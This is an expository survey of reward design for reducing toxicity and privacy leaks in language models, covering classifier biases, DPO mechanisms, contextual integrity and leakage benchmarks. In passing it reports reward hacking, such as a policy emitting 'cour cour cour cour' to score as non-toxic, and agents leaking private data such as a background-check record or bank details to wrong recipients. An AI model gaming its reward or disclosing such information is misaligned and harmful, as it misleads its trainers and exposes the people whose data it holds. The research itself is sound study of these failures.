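Unannounced changes to Perspective had already caused trouble. Hartmann and colleagues describe a 2023 study that rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version of the classifier. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models in a widely used toxicity ranking. The problem is worse for developers who train against a hosted classifier, because an update can change the reward halfway through a project, which doesn't happen with a downloaded classifier.

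Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets to preserve a point of comparison. They recommend that new evaluations use human labels where possible, or open classifiers whose scores correspond to something measurable.

### One reward per answer or one per sentence

The simplest way to turn a toxicity score into a reward is to subtract it from 1. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 large this way with PPO, on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They compared a single reward for the whole continuation with a separate reward after each sentence.

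For the sentence rewards, they scored the text so far each time the model finished a sentence. If $P_j$ is the score of the first $j$ sentences together, the reward for sentence $j$ is

$$r_j = P_{j-1} - P_j$$

with $P_0 = 0$. Imagine that the assistant's letter to the landlord has three sentences. The first describes a broken boiler, the second calls him a parasite and the third gives a date for the repair. The cumulative scores are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6.

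| Sentence | Cumulative score | Sentence reward |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the boiler | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Insults the landlord | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Gives a date | 0.6 | 0 |

The whole-answer reward is 1 − 0.6, or 0.4. PPO attaches it to the last token of the letter, even though the sentence about the date did no harm. Linking the low reward to the insult takes training on many other letters. With sentence rewards, the largest deduction comes right after the insult.

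The sentence rewards add up to −0.6, which is the whole-answer reward minus 1. This is true of any letter because the intermediate scores cancel in the sum. Both methods therefore rank complete answers in the same order and differ only in how precisely they locate the fault. The cancellation also prevents an obvious form of reward hacking. If the third sentence were an apology that brought the score down to 0.3, it would earn +0.3, but the total would still be −0.3, which is worse than the −0.1 for a letter that stayed at 0.1 throughout.

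Wu and colleagues found that toxicity fell faster during training with sentence rewards. They reported the highest score among four continuations, averaged over the test prompts and three training runs:

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward per answer | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Wu and colleagues measured perplexity with a larger GPT-2 model, where lower values suggest more fluent writing. Sentence rewards cut measured toxicity by more than half with almost no loss of fluency. Two earlier methods, which adjust a model's word choices as it generates text, reached toxicity scores of 0.154 and 0.136 but more than doubled the perplexity. The drawback of sentence rewards is that the classifier has to run once per sentence.

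Perspective supplied both the reward and the test score, so the experiment can't show whether people would have found the text less abusive. The continuations were also at most 48 tokens long, enough for only two or three sentences. Identifying which part of the text is toxic should help more in a long answer, but Perspective would have been a poor choice for scoring one. Hartmann and colleagues report that it processes only the first 501 characters of its input, a limit missing from Jigsaw's documentation. Text after that limit can't change the cumulative score, so each additional sentence would earn zero reward, whatever it contained.

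### Correcting the bias against identity terms

In Jigsaw's early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" received high toxicity scores. Words for minority groups occur often in abusive comments, so a classifier can learn to treat the words as signs of abuse. A policy trained against such a classifier can raise its reward by not mentioning gay people.

Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models*, tried to correct this in the reward model. They used a Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million comments labelled for toxicity, about 405,000 of which were also labelled for the identities they mentioned. Their classifier learned six tasks at once, with most of the network shared between them. Two tasks were to decide whether a comment was toxic and to name the type of toxicity, and the other four were to identify any gender, religion,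 race or sexual orientation it mentioned. They hoped that a model trained to recognise mentions of Muslims separately from toxicity would be less likely to confuse them with insults to Muslims.

The extra tasks made the classifier considerably more accurate. It found 90% of toxic comments, compared with 71% for a version trained on the toxicity task alone. Of the comments it marked as toxic, 89% were toxic, up from 83%. These figures overstate how accurate both versions are, because the data excluded many comments on which raters disagreed. Faal and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters thought so and as non-toxic only if none did, and they left out the roughly one-fifth of comments that fell in between.

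They then trained the smallest GPT-2 model with PPO, using the classifier's output minus a KL penalty as the reward. On toxic prompts, expected maximum toxicity over 20 continuations fell from 0.64 to 0.17, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 70% to 4%.

Faal and colleagues also tested the model on neutral sentence openings about people from different groups. Before training, 45% of the openings about African Americans led to at least one toxic continuation, compared with 37% for European Americans. After training, both figures were 1.8%, and the highest for any racial group was 3.4%, for Asian Americans.

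This is a large improvement, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it came from correcting the bias, because Faal and colleagues did not train a second policy against the uncorrected classifier. That policy might have produced the same drop. They also measured toxicity with Perspective, which has identity biases of its own. A low toxicity score also doesn't show whether the model still writes sensibly about the group. For openings about religion, perplexity rose from 71 to 95, which suggests that the writing got worse.

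In a test without the KL penalty, the policy soon produced text such as "cour cour cour cour", which scores well because it is not toxic. This is an unusually clear case of reward hacking, and it shows why a toxicity score needs to be combined with something that rewards readable answers.

### What changes inside the model

A model that stops writing insults may have lost the ability to write them, or it may have kept the ability and stopped using it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the answer in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. The model represents each token as a list of 1,024 numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Much of what a layer adds comes from a component with 4,096 units, or neurons:

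$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$$

Each neuron has a fixed value vector $v_i$, which makes certain words more likely when the neuron adds it to the stream. The activation $m_i$ determines how much of it the neuron adds. It depends on how well the current text $x$ matches the neuron's key vector $k_i$. (Here $\sigma$ is the network's activation function, not the logistic function of the Bradley-Terry model.)

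To find the neurons behind toxic text, Lee and colleagues first trained a linear classifier on the model's final layer to recognise toxic comments, which it did with 94% accuracy. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the classifier's weights. Several of these mainly promoted swear words or insults. Subtracting one of them from the final layer lowered the average toxicity score on difficult prompts from 0.45 to 0.31.

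Next, Lee and colleagues trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, which reduced the toxicity score to 0.21. Every part of the network, including the toxic value vectors, stayed almost exactly the same. But small changes across the layers together shifted the residual stream so that it no longer matched the keys of the toxic neurons. These neurons still promoted insults but were less active, and the researchers could make the model toxic again by reactivating them.

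Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, dispute part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Then, in each original model, they set only the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their values after DPO. If quieting those neurons explained the drop in toxicity, this change should have reproduced most of it. It reproduced 24% of the drop in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

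The rest of the reduction came from small shifts in neurons throughout the network. After DPO, slightly more than half of all neurons moved the text away from the toxic direction and the others moved it towards it, for a net reduction in toxicity. Some of the helpful neurons promoted words opposite to toxic ones. When Yang, Sondej and colleagues changed every neuron that had moved away from toxicity, they got a larger reduction than DPO's in GPT-2 and Mistral, and about 85% of DPO's reduction in Llama and 94% in Gemma.

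Later work favours the distributed explanation. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports poor results from adapting an existing unlearning method to toxicity. It describes toxicity as spread over many layers, so its proposed method acts on several layers at once. But in both 2024 papers, DPO barely changes the value vectors, so under either explanation the model keeps most of what produces toxic text.

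Later training, or a user trying to provoke the model, could therefore bring the toxic behaviour back. Kini and colleagues found higher toxicity scores in models after reasoning training, which would fit that explanation, although they did not examine the neurons. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that training should erase the internal representations of toxic text instead of suppressing the output. In its test on the smallest GPT-2, erasure cut toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 0.51 to 0.19 with almost no change in perplexity. The paper also reports that erasure holds up against retraining and provocation better than methods that act only on outputs.

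All of these models are far smaller than current commercial systems. The two neuron studies examined DPO, and a penalty in a PPO or GRPO reward might change a model differently. The test scores are also less independent than they look. Lee and colleagues found their toxic neurons with a dataset of Jigsaw comments and measured the result with Perspective, while Yang, Sondej and colleagues used Detoxify, which was also trained on Jigsaw data. If the Jigsaw labels miss some kind of abuse, these studies would probably miss it too.

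### Abuse without abusive words

Blocking offensive words reduces toxic output only slightly. When Gehman and colleagues prevented GPT-2 from producing any word on a list of profanity and slurs, the share of toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 88% to 81%. Further training on non-toxic web pages brought it down to 59%.

Classifiers do more than match word lists, but they still struggle with politely worded toxic text. Hartmann and colleagues conclude from earlier audits that Perspective systematically misses hateful text that a reader needs background knowledge to recognise. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023) found in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* that language models can write implicitly toxic answers that the classifiers of the time mostly failed to detect.

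Training against such a classifier won't necessarily push a policy towards polite insults. Wen and colleagues report that penalising an ordinary classifier's score mainly made their model's answers non-toxic. This suggests that training usually leads to harmless answers, which are normally easier for a model to find than veiled abuse. But if a model already writes veiled abuse, the penalty does little to discourage it. Wen and colleagues also found that classifiers detected implicit toxicity much better after further training on labelled examples.

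The opposite error affects the tribunal complaint and the house-share advertisement. Detoxify tends to score profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent, according to its documentation, and guard models and cost models can make similar keyword errors. Perspective's scores also vary between languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and its English equivalent scored 0.97. A policy trained on these scores would learn to avoid the English word but have almost no reason to avoid the Hindi one.

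### Dialect

Perspective and several academic classifiers give African American English higher toxicity scores than they should. Two papers from 2021 showed the consequences for language models. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, by Xu and colleagues, found that detoxification made models worse at handling the language of marginalised groups. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, by Welbl and colleagues, found that it reduced models' coverage of text about these groups and text in their dialects. Faal and colleagues, who summarise both studies, add that stronger detoxification made the bias worse. These results are about older methods and models, but they identify the cause as classifiers that mistake a dialect for abuse, which would affect a reward in the same way.

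Reward models that learn from general preferences have a related problem with African American English. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 of them on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They used software to rewrite the prompts and answers in African American English and checked whether each model still gave the preferred answer the higher score. All 17 became less accurate, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

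In one case, the user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher when the text was in Standard American English, but scored an answer that gave the PIN as "1234" higher when the text was in African American English. Training on that reward would teach a policy to protect the partner's privacy or not depending on the user's dialect.

The evidence that reward models penalise the dialect itself is weaker. All 17 gave higher scores to the Standard American English versions of the answers, often by a wide margin. But software had produced the African American English versions by applying fixed rules, and speakers of the dialect had rated text from this kind of conversion as only moderately natural. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated. Six reward models scored the Standard American English texts higher, nine scored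 the African American English texts higher, and two showed no significant difference. Some of the penalty in the first test was therefore probably for awkward writing. Awkward writing may also explain some of the drop in accuracy, which Mire and colleagues measured only on the converted text.

A toxicity penalty cannot correct prejudice that never appears in the wording of an answer. Hofmann and colleagues reported in 2024 that covert prejudice against speakers of African American English persists after training on human feedback, and later tests on Llama 3 8B by Barnhart and colleagues suggest the same. Suppose a landlord asks an assistant to choose between two applicants, and it recommends the one whose letter is in Standard American English. A developer would detect the prejudice only by swapping the dialects of the two letters and checking whether the recommendation changed.

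For the errors that do appear in the wording, Hartmann and colleagues propose also giving the classifier the conversation and information about who is speaking and who the target is. This would help it distinguish the landlord's insult from the tenant's quotation of it, or a slur from a word that a group has reclaimed. It would also require developers to collect and store more personal data about speakers, their targets and the people who label the text, many of whom belong to the groups that abuse harms most.

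## What counts as a privacy leak and how leaks are measured

A classifier can often recognise an insult from the text alone, but whether a message leaks private information, such as a patient's bank balance, depends on who receives it. Researchers also use "leakage" for three different failures, and a reward based on a model's outputs detects some much better than others.

### Memorised, disclosed and inferred information

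A model can repeat personal data from its training text, as Carlini and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). Shao, Li and colleagues note in *PrivacyLens* (2024) that most earlier privacy tests checked for this kind of leak. A reward can penalise a memorised phone number only if the policy produces it during training and the scorer can identify it as real. An invented number can have the same format as a real one, as in Cho and Sun's experiment, and developers rarely have a list of what a model has memorised.

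A model can also disclose data from its context, meaning the files, messages and earlier turns it works with. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an agent, a language model that operates software for a user. A recruiter asks the agent, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. The agent finds a background-check record among the recruiter's documents and includes it, although the update didn't need it. A reward can detect this kind of leak better than other kinds, because the scorer can be given the same documents to compare with the message.

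The remaining kind of leak is inference, where somebody works out a fact that nobody stated. Suppose a tenant tells an assistant that she needs a second bedroom by March and has given up soft cheese, and the assistant tells the letting agent that she is pregnant. The message would not match anything in her files, because they contain no record of a pregnancy. A language model acting as judge might still detect the claim.

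A leak is harder to detect when each detail in the output is harmless but a reader can combine them to infer something private. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) tested for such leaks in agents that read private company documents and search the web. In one example, an agent makes two searches about a retailer's traffic growth in 2020 and a third that uses the figure 15%. Someone who sees all three can work out that the retailer's online traffic grew by 15%. The researchers therefore gave another language model the full list of searches and counted a leak if that model could answer private questions about the documents or state private facts without being given any questions.

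The experiment concerns company secrets, but several searches about a person can also combine to reveal private information. A reward that scores each search separately would miss the leak. If a model acts on an inference without stating it, for instance by showing the tenant only cheap flats because it has concluded that she is poor, there is no sentence to penalise.

### Contextual integrity and pattern matching

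Helen Nissenbaum set out the theory of contextual integrity in 2004. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, explain that it describes a flow of information by five parameters. For the clinic appointment, one flow looks like this:

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Sender | The assistant, acting for the patient |
| Recipient | The clinic's receptionist |
| Data subject | The patient |
| Type of information | Her doctor's referral |
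| Transmission principle | In confidence, to arrange treatment |

The transmission principle is the condition under which information passes, such as consent, confidentiality or need. Changing any one parameter can turn a proper flow into a violation. Shao and colleagues describe an employee whose private calendar shows a lunch with a recruiter. An assistant that mentions the lunch in an email to his manager exposes his job search. Mentioning the lunch would be acceptable if the assistant had learned of it from the transcript of a meeting the manager attended.

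A pattern detector checks only one of the five parameters, the type of information, and detects only types with a recognisable format. It is still attractive as a reward because it takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same text.

Replacing the pattern with a language model doesn't help much if the model isn't told the purpose of the message. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) had a language model remove private items from other agents' drafts without telling it what the task was. The share of drafts that leaked fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share that contained everything the task required also fell, from 63.3% to 22.5%.

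### Four hard cases

Suppose a user's files show that she has epilepsy. Her doctor should normally have that information, and her employer usually shouldn't. *Loose Lips* (2026) makes the same contrast between a physician and a bank's loan officer. If an assistant mentioned her epilepsy in a message to each of them, a search for identity numbers would flag neither message, and a list of medical terms would flag both. Contextual integrity distinguishes the messages by recipient. It also allows the message to her employer if she has asked the assistant to explain why she needs different shifts, because her request changes the transmission principle.

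A patient's wishes don't always decide whether sharing their medical information counts as a privacy leak. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu point out that US doctors have to report certain diseases. A patient may object to the report, but it serves public health, which is one of the purposes of medicine.

If a tenant asks how to reach a housing officer whose number is on the council's website, a check that matches phone-number patterns will penalise the correct answer. Under contextual integrity the answer is fine, because the council published the number for tenants to use. The same number could still be part of a violation if the assistant put it in a post urging strangers to ring the officer all day.

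When a user asks which delivery address the assistant has on file, she is both the recipient and the data subject, so the answer leaks nothing. A detector that matches address patterns still flags the reply. Giving the same address to someone else may be a leak. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) gives the example of an online marketplace purchase, where the retailer's delivery team needs the buyer's home address but its marketing team doesn't.

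Public facts that identify someone only in combination are difficult under both definitions. An anonymous review of a landlord might mention the street, the month the writer moved in and her job as a nurse. None of these details has a distinctive format, so pattern matching misses them. Checking each one against social norms doesn't help either, because she published them all herself. If an assistant combines them to identify her and gives the landlord her name, the violation is clear only when the evaluator treats her identity as a separate piece of information. Contextual integrity allows for this, but a scorer with a list of restricted items will catch the leak only if the list includes the writer's identity.

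### PrivacyLens and its two leakage rates

Shao and colleagues used contextual integrity to build a test with 493 cases. Each case starts from an information flow that would violate a privacy norm and describes that flow using all five parameters of contextual integrity. The researchers drew the flows from US regulations, research on vulnerable groups and suggestions from crowd workers, and kept only those that at least two of three annotators considered privacy-sensitive.

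GPT-4 expanded each flow into a short story, and then into a record of an agent at work. The record contains the user's instruction, the agent's searches through simulated email, calendars and notes, and the results. The stories avoid words such as "confidential", which would reveal the answer. The record stops just before the agent sends its message, and the model under test writes that message.

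A small language model, Mistral 7B, then judges whether a reader could infer any of the sensitive items from the message. If so, the message counts as a leak. The model can catch a paraphrase that Lan and colleagues' keyword rule would miss. On a sample of messages, its judgments matched those of the majority of human annotators 92% of the time.

The leakage rate is the share of all answers that leak. Because a useless answer often leaks nothing, Shao and colleagues also report an adjusted leakage rate, which counts only helpful answers:

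$$\text{leakage rate} = \frac{\text{answers that leak}}{\text{all answers}}, \qquad \text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{helpful answers that leak}}{\text{helpful answers}}$$

Suppose a model writes 100 answers and 40 of them leak. Sixty of the answers are helpful, and 30 of those leak. The leakage rate is 40/100, or 40%, and the adjusted rate, which counts only helpful answers, is 30/60, or 50%. The leakage rate is lower because only 10 of the 40 unhelpful answers leak, so it understates how often the model leaks when it does what the user asked. A model that refuses everything has a leakage rate of zero but no adjusted rate, because it has no helpful answers.

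The adjusted rate has two weaknesses. It leaves out the 10 leaks in unhelpful answers, although a message can fail at its task and still expose someone. Goel and Gurevych recorded an agent that disclosed medical information during a failed calendar action. The rate also depends on judging helpfulness, and Mistral and the human annotators agreed only moderately on that. Their agreement was 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.82 for leaks.

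Goel and Gurevych use a variant that needs no such judgement, dividing the leakage rate by the share of tasks that the model didn't refuse. GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8% of their scenarios but refused 41.9% of them, so it leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted. Claude Opus 4.7 refused only 1.7%, so its rate barely changed, from 13.7% to 14.0%. The two models' unadjusted rates look similar, but GPT-5.4's is low in large part because it refused so many tasks.

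### Stated norms and actual behaviour

Shao and colleagues also asked each model directly whether the information flow in a case would be acceptable. GPT-4 answered correctly 98% of the time but leaked information in 26% of cases when it had to write the message. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 99.8% correctly and leaked in 38%. Adding an instruction to protect privacy reduced GPT-4's leakage rate by less than two percentage points. Some models mentioned privacy in their written reasoning and then leaked the information.

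Part of this gap comes from the test. The correct answer was always "no", so a model that objected to every flow would have scored 100%. The question also identifies the sensitive item, whereas an agent has to notice it among other notes. The two measures are only weakly related. For example, Llama 3 8B answered only 31% of the questions correctly, but even among helpful answers it leaked less than GPT-4 (23% compared with 27%).

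These models date from 2023 and 2024, and reminders seem to work better on newer ones. Goel and Gurevych told Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to name the recipient and the applicable norms before writing anything. Average leakage on attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of answers with all the required information rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. The two studies used different tests, so the comparison is loose, but the result suggests that current models can work out many privacy norms that they don't apply unless prompted. Lan and colleagues found that training can also reduce leakage on PrivacyLens.

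### Leakage in 2026 models

Guo and colleagues have published the most recent figures for leading models. They built 936 tasks in which an agent works across applications such as Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. No task asks for protected information, but the wording often tempts the agent to include too much, for example by requesting a briefing that is complete in itself. GPT-5.4 judged whether any protected item reached someone who shouldn't have it. They ran each task five times. The table shows nine of their 12 combinations of model and agent software, with completion measured on the first run:

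| Model and agent software | Tasks completed | Leaked in first run | Leaked in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 93.8% | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
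| Grok 4.6, OpenAI Agents SDK | 95.5% | 88.1% | 95.7% |
| Kimi K3, Google ADK | 98.2% | 92.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

Refusals can't explain the differences, because every agent completed nearly all the tasks. For Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, the leakage rate among completed tasks must lie between 30.5% and 33.5%, however the leaks were split between completed and uncompleted tasks. The same model leaked 11 percentage points more often in OpenClaw, so training the model controls only part of the risk.

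Leak rates varied even more with the type of information. On average, the agents leaked 84.7% of personal preferences and 76.5% of booking details, but only 29.4% of Social Security numbers and 17.1% of credit card details. A penalty based on number formats would therefore mainly target the data that agents already leak least.

None of these rates estimates how often agents leak in everyday use, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenClaw, had already leaked. That selection may also raise GPT-6 Astra's leak rate relative to other companies' models, if successive OpenAI models share weaknesses.

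Goel and Gurevych also searched for scenarios likely to cause leaks, and warn against reading their rates as estimates of real-world risk. Twelve of their 15 agents leaked in more than half of the scenarios, with an average of 67.9%. In one run, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send an acquaintance the remaining items on a to-do list. It sent all 12, including vet and plumber errands that the acquaintance had no reason to know about. The request was ambiguous enough that a hurried human assistant might have done the same.

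Ebead and colleagues studied conversations in which one language model plays a person with private information and another plays someone who asks for it. In some scenarios the information is needed but the wrong person asks, as when a fellow student requests the bank details that a billing office needs for a refund. In others, the rightful recipient asks. They tested four models with 27 conversations of each kind. All four models gave the information to the rightful recipient every time. They also gave it to the wrong person in 12 to 18 of the 27 conversations:

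| Model | Shared with the wrong person, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18 |

A genuine need seems to make a request persuasive even when the person asking has no right to the answer. When Gemini 2.5 Flash played someone with memories of being sceptical, the number of conversations in which it shared information with the wrong person fell from 16 to 12, but the number in which it refused the rightful recipient rose from none to five.

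The 27 conversations come from only nine scenarios, each run three times, so small differences between models mean little. The four models were also role-playing people, who may be gullible, and none is a current flagship model. The study is better evidence of how a conversation can lead to disclosure than of how often a 2026 assistant would leak private information.

### How closely the tests follow the theory

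Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that research on language models uses the vocabulary of contextual integrity but omits much of the theory. Most of the nine papers they reviewed, including *PrivacyLens*, describe flows with all five parameters, but only one paper treats privacy as appropriate flow rather than as secrecy, legal compliance or sharing as little as possible. They also reject the term "privacy leakage" because it suggests that the problem is information getting out.

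Their main complaint is that none of the nine papers establishes what the norms are. The papers instead use substitutes, usually laws or surveys, and *PrivacyLens* uses both. An act can be legal and still violate someone's privacy, as photographing a stranger on a train may do. Surveys record what people prefer, which can differ from the norm. Many patients, for example, might prefer that doctors never reported a disease.

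The theory also requires assessing whether a norm is legitimate, which none of the papers does. This involves asking who gains and who loses from an information flow, how it affects values such as fairness, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. The assessment matters for AI assistants because they create flows that existing norms may not cover, and a reward based on those norms could penalise a new flow that benefits everyone involved.

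Much of the same criticism applies to Guo and colleagues' newer benchmark. They chose protected items from a fixed list of 39 sensitive types and checked them against the text of privacy laws. A language model then judged each item while playing three people, one strict about privacy, one pragmatic and one unconcerned. The researchers kept an item only if all three agreed that sharing it would be wrong. Agreement between three roles played by one model is weak evidence of what a community expects, although the researchers report that human checks largely supported the results.

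Lan and colleagues reply that norms vary, change over time and may be impossible to encode completely, but that even systems that only partly follow contextual integrity can make agents more trustworthy. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept that the work they criticise has value, provided its claims are more modest.

The reply is convincing for clear cases. Laws, surveys and careful reflection would probably all lead to the conclusion that a receptionist shouldn't receive a patient's bank balance, so a developer can reasonably train on any of them. Guo and colleagues require unanimity, which favours cases like this. The reply is less convincing for a disease report or a message to an employer about epilepsy, where the substitutes may conflict with one another and with the norm. A policy trained on one of them will learn its answer even if that answer is wrong, and a low leakage rate on clear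 cases would not reveal the mistake.

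## Rewards that penalise disclosure of personal data

If a developer can list what a message should include and what it should leave out, a program can check the message against both lists and compute a reward. Lan and colleagues trained small open models this way in 2025 and called the method CI-RL, for contextual integrity reinforcement learning. Two other groups built rewards for more complicated systems: an assistant that passes parts of a request to another company's model, and a research agent whose web searches look harmless individually.

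### The CI-RL training data and reward

Lan and colleagues had GPT-4 write the training examples in three steps. Each example started from a medium (email or chat), one of ten areas of life such as healthcare or work, and one of three transmission principles: leave out anything unrelated to the task, share no more than the task needs, or don't pass on details about a third person who hasn't agreed. GPT-4 expanded each combination into outlines that named the sender, the recipient and the kinds of information to share or withhold. It then filled these in with invented names, numbers and conversations, and chose a short keyword for each item. This produced 729 examples, with 590 for training, 66 for picking the best version of each model and 73 for the final test.

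In one example, a student asks for an email to a tutoring centre. The required items are her name, her course and her trouble with integrals. The restricted items are her street address, her uncle's poor health and the C− she got in her last exam. The model receives all six under neutral labels such as "background", so the labels don't reveal which items are restricted.

Lan and colleagues prompt the model to explain whether sharing each item is necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate. The model must put this reasoning inside one pair of tags and the finished email inside another. A response missing either pair earns −1. For all other responses, the program searches only the email for keywords. They trained with GRPO on 16 responses per prompt and set the KL coefficient to only 0.001, so the policy could move far from its starting point if doing so increased the reward.

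### When a leak earns more than silence

Take the patient's message to her clinic, with three required items and two restricted ones. With a weight $\alpha$ on the required items and $\gamma$ on the restricted ones, the reward is

$$R = \alpha\,\frac{\text{required keywords present}}{\text{all required keywords}} - \gamma\,\frac{\text{restricted keywords present}}{\text{all restricted keywords}}$$

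Suppose the assistant sends everything the clinic needs and also the bank balance. With both weights at 1, the message earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is more than the 0 earned by sending nothing. If a developer lowers $\alpha$ to 0.25, the same message earns 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so sending nothing earns more.

| Message | $\alpha=1$, $\gamma=1$ | $\alpha=0.25$, $\gamma=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| The three required items only | 1 | 0.25 |
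| The three required items and the bank balance | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| The whole file | 0 | −0.75 |
| Nothing useful | 0 | 0 |

The careful message comes first under both settings, and would under any positive weights. The weights matter when the model can't tell which list an item belongs to. If items of some kind turn out to be required with probability $p$ and restricted otherwise, including one raises the expected reward when

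$$\frac{\alpha p}{3} > \frac{\gamma(1-p)}{2}$$

$p$ must be above 0.6 with equal weights, and above 0.86 with weights of 0.25 and 1. The heavier penalty makes the policy withhold anything it is moderately unsure about, including information the clinic needs.

Because the formula divides by the number of restricted items in a file, the penalty for each leak shrinks as that number grows. If the patient's file held ten restricted items instead of two, each leak would lower the reward by only a tenth of a point, so the threshold under equal weights would drop from 0.6 to 0.23. A developer could avoid this by subtracting a fixed amount per leaked item. The formula also penalises leaking a diagnosis no more than leaking a loan reference.

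### What changing the weights did

Lan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, under five pairs of weights. On their own test cases, utility is the share of messages that contain every required keyword, integrity is the share that contain no restricted keyword, and "both" is the share that meet both conditions. The last three columns come from *PrivacyLens*, where another language model judges leaks and rates helpfulness from 0 to 3.

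| $\alpha$, $\gamma$ | Utility | Integrity | Both | Helpfulness | Leakage rate | Adjusted leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.25 | 71.9% | 71.9% | 48.4% | 2.12 | 38.5% | 39.3% |
| 1, 0.5 | 76.6% | 78.1% | 59.4% | 2.02 | 35.7% | 38.6% |
| 1, 1 | 67.2% | 75.0% | 48.4% | 2.08 | 33.7% | 33.9% |
| 0.5, 1 | 71.9% | 79.7% | 57.8% | 1.98 | 34.1% | 36.1% |
| 0.25, 1 | 68.8% | 82.8% | 57.8% | 2.01 | 32.3% | 35.3% |

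Lan and colleagues conclude that more weight on required keywords generally improves utility and more weight on restricted ones improves integrity. The two extremes fit this conclusion, with integrity 11 points higher and leakage on *PrivacyLens* 6 points lower when restricted keywords get the most weight than when required ones do. The settings in between don't follow the same pattern. Utility peaks at weights of 1 and 0.5 and is lowest with equal weights, which also give the lowest adjusted leakage rate.

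The test set is too small to show whether the choice of setting affects integrity. Most of the percentages are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the researchers scored 64 of the 73 test cases. If so, each case is worth 1.6 points, and the highest and lowest integrity scores differ by only seven cases. Each integrity score has a standard error of about 5 points. The formula also suggests that any effect would be modest, because the careful message earns the most reward under all five settings.

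### Results by model

With equal weights, CI-RL raised integrity in all six instruction-tuned models that Lan and colleagues trained:

| Model | Utility | Integrity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.9% → 43.7% | 37.5% → 59.4% | 4.7% → 26.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.1% → 51.6% | 31.2% → 57.8% | 12.5% → 28.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% → 67.2% | 46.9% → 75.0% | 29.7% → 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.2% → 64.1% | 51.6% → 78.1% | 37.5% → 50.0% |
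| Mistral 7B | 67.3% → 82.8% | 38.8% → 89.1% | 24.5% → 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 79.7% | 38.1% → 62.5% |

The models didn't learn to stay silent, because utility rose in four of them and fell by only one to three points in the other two. The 5-point gain in utility for Qwen2.5-7B is about three test cases, but its 28-point gain in integrity is about 18 cases and hard to put down to chance. Even so, more than half of that model's messages still had a fault after training. (The starting scores for Mistral and Llama fit neither 64 nor 73 cases. The researchers may have scored those two on fewer cases before training than after, so their gains are less certain.)

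Models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 did worse. In Lan's doctoral dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), the integrity of a version based on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 35.9% to 68.7%, still well below that of the ordinary Llama model. A 14-billion-parameter version based on Qwen rose from 29.7% to 75.0%, but its utility fell from 73.4% to 60.1%. Lan suspects that these models had specialised in science and code at the expense of everyday situations.

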